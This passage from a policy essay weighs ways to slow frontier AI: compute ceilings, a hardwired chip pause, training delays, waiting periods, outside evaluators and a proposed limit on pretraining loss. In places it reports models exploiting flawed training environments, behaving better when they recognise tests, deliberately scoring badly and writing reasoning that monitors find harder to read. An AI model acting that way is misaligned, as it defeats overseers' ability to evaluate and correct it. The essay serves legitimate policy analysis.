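He admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. He recommends milder steps than a ceiling: governments would track chips, keep the chip industry concentrated in a few countries, pay for better monitoring technology and start talks with China. These steps would also help a government that wanted only to enforce reporting rules.

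Technical control may be getting harder while political support grows. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. A government that waits might find a treaty easier to agree on but harder to enforce. Barnett's preparations make sense whether or not a government waits, but the same can't be said of any particular compute limit.

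### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a halt that relies on chip design. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, call it a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new leading models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Some would have a particular model's parameters built into their circuits. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would retire the old ones. In the English version of the article, in Mint, they say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

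The estimate assumes that the United States and China would both want the pause, provided each could check on the other. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the plan could not last the full ten years without both countries. The estimate also assumes that a few companies will continue to control the supply of chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that copying the whole supply chain would take even an advanced country more than a decade. China has been trying for years, but Fithian thinks it is still far from success.

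Governments would also have to find and register most of the chips that already exist. Fithian expects tax and sales records to reveal them, since a business that hid $10 million of equipment would lose the tax deduction. Those records would be less useful for finding chips that a state is hiding. Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would have to use tools that are still in development to confirm that nobody was training on them.

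Finally, a ban can work only if cheating takes a great many chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and a run that size would be very hard to disguise. But as training becomes more efficient, a violator would need fewer chips. The table shows how many of the same chips it would take to match that run in the same time.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
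|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 44,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| Threefold | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
| Sixfold | 2,800 | 13 | Less than 1 |

A violator would presumably want something better than Astra, which everyone could still use. A run ten times as large would need ten times as many chips, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, that adds only another 15 months. A ten-year pause therefore requires efficiency gains to slow to well below the lowest of the usual estimates. The pause itself would help slow them, since researchers would have fewer and older chips for experiments. However, Eichengreen and colleagues would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research on training-capable chips, and efficiency gains made there could shorten the pause unless somebody controlled which results left the preserves.

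The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler temporary pause within the United States, which would require companies to spend all their compute on running models. They would have none left for experiments, so officials would not have to decide which research to forbid. Like the hardwired pause, this proposal has no FLOP figure that can become outdated.

### Forgone benefits

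Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful AI, but their main reply is that people would keep everything they already had. People would therefore lose less at first than a limit of 10^24 FLOP suggests, because the best existing AI system would still be legal. The loss would grow later as people thought of the medicines or discoveries that a better model might have brought.

Investors seem to expect some loss. When AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, shares in Nvidia fell 3 per cent and shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, fell 11 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that growth would hardly slow, since companies could keep selling their current models. Eichengreen and colleagues are concerned that the owners of those models would face no new competitors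 and might need price regulation.

A more basic disagreement is whether the danger justifies any general halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of even a milder slowdown outweigh its drawbacks. They would set thresholds for how far AI has automated AI research and, if companies crossed them, use incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. This would target the activity that worries MIRI most without restricting other large training runs. But it would require a reliable measure of automation, and it would take effect only once automation was well advanced, which is later than MIRI thinks safe.

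### Rivalry between states

President Trump answered the executives' appeal by saying that the United States must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. Scher and colleagues agree that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone. They estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between only the two countries might hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

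ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too. This is a good argument for a slower pace but a weaker one for a ceiling, because if American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would eventually pass them even with nothing left to copy.

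A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. In Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, Jeremie Harris calls that a "non-starter". He expects a disaster with many deaths to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal when neither can verify what the other is doing. Fithian accepts that the verification tools need more work but argues that they don't have to be perfect if the only violations that matter involve 100,000 chips. The table shows that this argument holds for the first few years.

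### Surveillance and exemptions

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse because whoever controlled a superintelligence could hold more power than any government has today. They also suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. The comparison will persuade readers who think superintelligence is close, but Scher and colleagues are also asking those who doubt it to accept decades of monitoring to prevent something that might not happen.

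The monitoring would also tend to grow. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that any such policy may have a breakdown point, at which training runs are too small for anyone to police, and a government can delay reaching it only by monitoring smaller buildings and more people. Limits on research are meant to prevent this, but they also require surveillance.

MIRI's draft treaty would let the technical body approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving cars, medicine, safety tests and other uses it considered safe, and would allow lighter inspections at sensitive military sites. Hospitals and armies would oppose an agreement without such provisions. But to exempt a very large medical model, officials would have to decide before training whether it would stay a medical model, and MIRI chose a compute limit precisely because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do. Either superpower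 could veto an exemption, which should prevent the most reckless ones, though the two governments could also bargain with each other over which exemptions to allow.

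## Limits stated in time: training length, delays and waiting periods

A limit in days or weeks is easier to picture than one of 10^26 FLOP, and it might seem a simpler alternative to a compute ceiling. But time is only one of three factors that determine training compute:

training compute = number of chips × useful speed per chip × training time

Useful speed is lower than a chip's top speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Twice as many chips would take about 58 days.

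| Chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,157 |
| 25,000 | 116 |
| 50,000 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 29 |

A limit on training length alone restrains little. If a government banned training runs longer than 60 days, a developer with 25,000 chips could rent another 25,000 and finish in time. It would pay about the same, since the total chip-hours wouldn't change, although it is harder to keep more chips working together. The rule would mainly hold back developers who couldn't get more chips, and they are rarely the ones training the most capable models. Faster chips would weaken the rule further by allowing more training within 60 days.

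To restrain compute, a government that limits training length would also have to limit the number and speed of the chips. MIRI's draft treaty sets no maximum training length, but its limit of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings means that a large hidden run would take years.

### How long training runs last

Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Its data cover 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

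This growth should stop by itself, because very long runs don't pay. Consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute by the deadline is proportional to:

e^(r × start date) × (deadline − start date)

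A training run that must finish by a set date gets the most effective compute if it lasts 1/r years, where r is the continuous annual rate at which training methods and the computation a dollar buys improve together. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold combined. The natural logarithm of 4.05 gives r as 1.4, so the best length is about 0.7 years. Epoch AI puts it at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time kept growing at its recent rate, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029.

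The threefold figure now looks low. With the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues, the same formula gives a best training length of 5.7 months, which the trend would have reached in early 2026. Fithian's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months fits this shorter length. If Anthropic's methods have been improving as fast as METR's findings suggest, the best length for its training runs might be only two or three months.

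A legal maximum of nine months would constrain hardly anyone, and even fewer as methods improved faster. It could remain law for decades without any effect. A maximum of one month would affect nearly all large developers, but they could respond by using more chips.

The calculation assumes that a developer can't bring in improvements once a run has started. Epoch AI thinks that, with some engineering effort, developers can add newly bought chips mid-run. New methods are harder to add. OpenAI repeatedly changed the design of OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, while training it. It then trained another version from scratch using the final design. The new version needed a fifth as much training and won 98 per cent of its games against the old one. OpenAI could not have avoided the longer run by waiting, however, because it worked out the final design during that run.

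### Where a run begins and ends

OpenAI Five also shows why a training run is hard to time. Developers regularly save a model during training and can resume from any saved version, with new data or a changed design. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Training those models could count as new runs of a few weeks each, or as continuations of a run that began with the base model's pretraining.

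If a time limit applied to each stage of training separately, a developer under a 60-day limit could train for 59 days, save the model and begin a "new" run the next day. If the limit covered all the stages together, regulators would have to decide whether to count the months between stages when the model sat unused. European law avoids this problem by adding up compute, because gaps between stages don't change the total. A regulator could similarly count only the hours when chips were running and multiply by the number of chips, but that would be a compute limit in different units.

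### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The time limits that AI companies set for themselves postpone a training run, or some use of a finished model, so that safety work can catch up. Anthropic first made a commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but it didn't fix the length of the pause.

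Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy well before it dropped the pause. It had promised to define each level of safeguards before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level without defining the fourth in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that it had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. It had not published the promised tests for early signs of those capabilities.

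In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It has since argued that stopping while rivals continue does little for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's October filing for its stock-market listing to mean that it would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. According to Fudan University's summary of an AI laboratory's report, the laboratory similarly argues that a company that halts alone falls behind in technology and sales without making the world much safer. The laboratory concludes that a pause should depend on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, with checks.

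Critics reply that such a condition may never be met. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches recalls saying that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge that applied only if every rival slowed down too. In November 2026, a coalition declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, citing the February decision as one of its reasons. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects the condition on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do.

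Anthropic's argument against pausing is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. If it stopped for two years, its rivals would overtake it and it would have little influence over the systems they built. A delay of a few weeks or months would not have that effect. Amodei says Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The company was still among the leaders afterwards.

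The 2023 pledge came under pressure because nobody could say in advance how long a pause would last. A company might have had to stop until researchers solved a problem, which could take years. Rivals add to the pressure. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

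### The six-week delay

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that such changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

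In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months.

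Anthropic is using the time mainly for security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This work makes the delay more meaningful than its length alone would, since a company could wait six weeks without fixing anything.

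Smaller experiments continued, however. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from a simulation in which AI speeds up AI research as it takes over more of the work. The simulated company delays its pretraining run but continues its research and development. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

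Two or three days is only about 6 per cent of six weeks. The result is plausible if most progress comes from better methods, because researchers can keep improving them during the delay and then use them in the postponed run. They can also continue reinforcement learning on models they already have. Amodei could still be right that the delay is costly, because the next large model may reach customers several weeks late even if the company's research is only a few days behind where it would have been.

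WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

### Waiting periods

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, the company may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei also proposed a legally required waiting period for all frontier companies, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He wants to prevent a rapid cycle in which each model helps build a better one before anyone has understood the last.

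A waiting period interrupts that cycle every time a company trains a better model, whereas Anthropic's delay happens only once. In Lifland's simulations, repeated waits therefore have a much larger effect:

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

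These are medians of widely spread results. The second row also assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

Häggström gets a higher figure from a simpler calculation. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to control its models after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress stops during each wait. The 14-day rule then delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Lifland's simulated delay of about four weeks is roughly a third of that. The two calculations have different end points, but the simulated delay is bound to be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

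Both critics want longer waits. Lifland considers the idea promising and thinks 60 to 90 days is a good start. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt even the 60-day minimum until the law also binds his competitors. After dropping the 2023 pledge, Anthropic attached the same condition to pausing, although it accepted a 14-day wait without that condition.

As methods improve, a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable systems, but a fixed waiting period becomes stricter. Under a rule that keeps each new model out of capabilities research for 90 days, a company that trains a better model every six months can't use its newest one in that research about half the time. A company that trains one every month always has to use a model about three generations old. Companies are already moving towards the faster pace. OpenAI had its candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra ready within a month of releasing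 GPT-6 Astra.

A limit stated in time can keep working as AI speeds up, without a legislature having to keep changing the number. But companies also give up more by obeying it. A company that could build its next model much faster with its newest system would press hard for a shorter wait or for exceptions, and the pressure would be greatest when the wait mattered most.

The rule also needs a clear starting point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to a stricter proposal, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The reader argued that it would be hard to decide when training had ended, and that capabilities might meanwhile build up without the real-world use that reveals alignment problems. Continued training makes it especially hard to decide when the wait begins. If the wait applies only once to each base model, a company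 can wait 14 days and then use a version it improved the day before. But a company that trains its model continuously can never use it if every update restarts the wait. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would have to decide how large an improvement restarts the wait.

The exemption for safety work adds another distinction to enforce, between safety research and other research. A better way to detect cheating in training could make a model both safer and more capable, and a team that wanted the newest model two weeks early would have reason to call its work safety research. Westover and Sheffield's proposed limit on research spending has the same problem.

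### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay. The company had not published its original November date, and outsiders won't see pretraining begin in January. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the safety work is good enough. Outsiders can't confirm the 14-day wait either, since Anthropic has not said that anyone will check which research jobs use the new model or publish a record of them.

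There is some outside evidence for the delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors in its October filing that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model to protect its models against theft. Tech Trenches puts the delay at more than a month. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But the filing came five weeks before Amodei's essay, which makes the delay look less like a new concession.

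Amodei would address the problem by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed giving groups such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

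A company's computer systems can record which jobs use a model and when. An evaluator who could read those records and question the staff could detect most breaches of the 14-day waiting period. Jobs near the line between safety and capabilities research would be the hardest to judge, but an outside evaluator's judgement would still be better than the company's own.

A delay is harder to verify, because it depends on what the company would otherwise have done. An evaluator can see that pretraining began in January but has to find out whether the company could and would have started in November. The chips might not have been ready, or the researchers might have wanted more time anyway. A company could largely solve this by giving evaluators its training schedule in advance and having them record any changes.

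In practice, evaluators have less access than Amodei's proposal suggests. In his commentary on the November essay, Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says companies have not provided full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic removed part of METR's autumn assessment of the company, an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow its research. Readers would need that analysis to judge how much a delay or a waiting period achieves.

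The comparison with banks also leaves out the power to punish. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR cannot. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog adds that companies grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it. A company might welcome evaluators while their findings caused it little trouble, then restrict their access once the findings could delay a training run.

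Amodei's November proposals would partly answer this objection by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators and letting the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. For now, evaluators can tell the public whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day rule only if the company shows them the records and lets them publish their findings.

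## OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction loss, and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, eight days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting how well a pretrained model may predict text, rather than its training compute or time. He wants AI companies to agree on a limit and not go past it until they can understand and monitor AI better. Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan agreed that prediction loss is a valuable measure of progress but thought it would make a poor limit on its own.

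### How a limit on loss would work

Before each token of a text, a pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on that token depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability)

Suppose a sentence begins "She locked the" and the next word is "door". A model that gave "door" a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that word. A probability of one quarter would double the loss to 1.39, and a probability of one would make it zero. Prediction loss is the average over all the tokens of a long test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction loss, so it is 2 for a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half and 4 for one that always gives it one quarter. The test text has to be "held out", meaning that the model did not see it in training and so cannot reproduce it from memory.

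A limit on loss might outlast a compute ceiling because it also restricts gains from better algorithms, which lower the loss reached with a given amount of compute. If pretraining methods become three times as efficient, a developer will reach the permitted loss with a third of the compute and have to stop. Under a compute ceiling, the developer could still use the full compute allowance and get a better model.

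A developer could also tell when a model was nearing the limit, because it can watch the loss fall during pretraining. Kaplan notes that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be afterwards. A company could therefore plan a run to finish at the limit, or stop early. Outsiders would find compliance much harder to check. They can count chips and measure electricity from outside a data centre, but they need access to the model or the company's records to learn the loss.

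### Pachocki's case for successive limits

Pachocki proposed the limit in an essay on OpenAI's website, which also gives the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. He argues that pretraining creates most of a model's general ability, and that later techniques such as reinforcement learning mainly bring it out. As loss falls, new abilities appear that nobody predicted. The table gives his examples, and its third column converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

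| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Next range to watch | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies concrete goals developers must meet before they cross it. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. His example of a condition is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well on models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and the models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

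Pachocki worries mainly that AI will speed up research on pretraining. After moving to a model with a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, too fast for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 around March. At the old rate, it would not reach 0.70 until the spring of 2028. Less than a year of data is a weak basis for a forecast,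 but if the new rate holds, companies have only months to agree on a limit above 0.70.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. He also questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since OpenAI was improving many other things at the same time. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores. The relationship between loss and ability therefore seems too unstable for anyone to say what a loss limit of 0.70 would prevent.

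Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't measure any task people care about, that companies' figures are hard to compare, and that loss misses improvements made after pretraining. He admits that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some text is unpredictable even in principle. For example, a programmer can give a variable almost any name. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.3, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove about a sixth of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would remove half. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum, so companies might have to argue over the second or third decimal place.

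### A weaker model with a lower loss

Kaplan's first objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability scale:

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
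| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress. OpenAI achieved it through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, at almost the same loss.

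These scores come from a competitor that uses some private tests, but Epoch AI's public scale ranks the four models in the same order, and its scores are within about two points of these.

Anthropic's own models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Of two more recent models, an internal one from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4.

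Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss gains from reasoning. A limit on loss would miss them too. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the industry had adopted a limit of 0.90 in 2023, that limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3, and would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

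The limit might restrict the companies more now, because both have returned to improving pretraining. Anthropic's prediction loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Sonnet models, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Its best internal model reached 0.225 in November and scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2. The companies would have had less reason to make these improvements if reinforcement learning could supply all the progress they wanted. A limit on loss would probably slow them down, but nobody knows how much progress they could make by training a permitted base model harder.

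### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily raise their measured loss without making the finished model worse. According to 机器之心's summary of his examples, a developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters) near the end of pretraining. It could add a second training objective, or use a method such as text diffusion that doesn't train the model directly on next-token prediction. It could also leave the test text in a format unlike the training data, so the model predicts it badly.

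Some of these choices might have innocent reasons, which would make a deliberate breach hard to prove. They would also do almost no harm to the company's business, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. But to get a poor capability score, a company must either make its product worse or mislead the people testing it, and Kaplan thinks auditors could detect that deception more easily.

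This argument works better for models on sale than for internal ones. Anthropic uses its strongest model only internally, so a low score would not lose it customers. Internal models are also the most likely to speed up AI research. A capability limit would therefore need outside testers for the same models as a limit on loss, and the testers would have to look for models that deliberately do badly. Compute is still harder to fake than loss or capability scores.

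### The risk of relying on reinforcement learning

If a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will have more reason to take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it more heavily with reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, which a limit on pretraining loss would not cover. Kaplan thinks the result could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and score the results. If the scoring has a flaw, training can reward the model for exploiting it, and the habit may spread to other situations. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, evidence points to defective environments as one cause of some recent incidents.

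Kaplan supports his view with misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four recent models. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

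Even without that problem, the scores would not settle the question, because they compare stronger and weaker base models from one company after similar later training. Kaplan predicts what happens when a company keeps the base model fixed and increases reinforcement learning, so testing his prediction would require a series of models trained that way. His account of defective environments is more persuasive, since heavier training gives a model more chances to learn from each flaw.

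OpenAI has reason to fear stronger pretraining because it found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads the reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts the problem and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. But he expects better pretraining to produce better monitors too, and he thinks it is riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

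That criticism applies fully only to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which could cover reinforcement learning, though he did not specify the other measurements.

Neither version would stop research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Kaplan's point that companies could look for better training methods while the limit was in place. They could then use all of them at once when the limit rose. The first model trained under the new limit might reach it within weeks, which would leave little time to study models between the old limit and the new one.

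### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different test data and in different units, so Anthropic's lower best published loss (0.225, compared with OpenAI's 0.732) does not show that its model is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Part of the difficulty is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well. One divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, the other into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.00. The total loss is 200 in both cases, but the second model looks worse per token. Dividing by the length of the text removes the difference:

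bits per byte = total loss ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.29. The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI changed its encoding between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve does not correct for that change.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same encoding, so the figures needed no conversion. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, called this access a special case and said other companies might have to report bits per byte and would need different test sets.

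A common test set is harder to arrange than a common unit. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which other developers have not trained on because it has never been public. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as calling the codebase "a very good held out". Giving every competitor a copy would remove that advantage, since they could then train on it. With a copy, a developer trying to stay above a minimum loss would also know what kind of text to leave out of pretraining and teach the model later.

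Code is also a narrow test. Pachocki admits that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general ability because of what OpenAI trained them on. A model trained mainly on biology might predict OpenAI's code badly and still be dangerous. An outside evaluator could test every company's base models on a varied, secret test set, but companies would have to give the evaluator those models before release.

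### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. Companies would track its general capability, for example on the Epoch AI scale, and test directly whether it can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. To give them time, companies would wait before using a new model to help with capabilities research.

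The capability scale would count gains that loss misses, including the full improvement from reinforcement learning, because Ho and colleagues' method assumes nothing about how ability grows with time or training compute. A limit on this scale could also last longer than one based on a single test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, researchers can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, so they can replace tests that have become too easy and keep the same scale. Someone would still have to choose the new tests, and outsiders cannot check a score that depends on Anthropic's private tests.

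All these measures except loss require a trained model, so they cannot support the kind of ban MIRI wants. They better fit Kaplan's narrower aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. That danger begins when a company uses a new model to develop its successor, and an evaluator with enough time and access could act before then. Lorica similarly thinks that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

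### No agreed number

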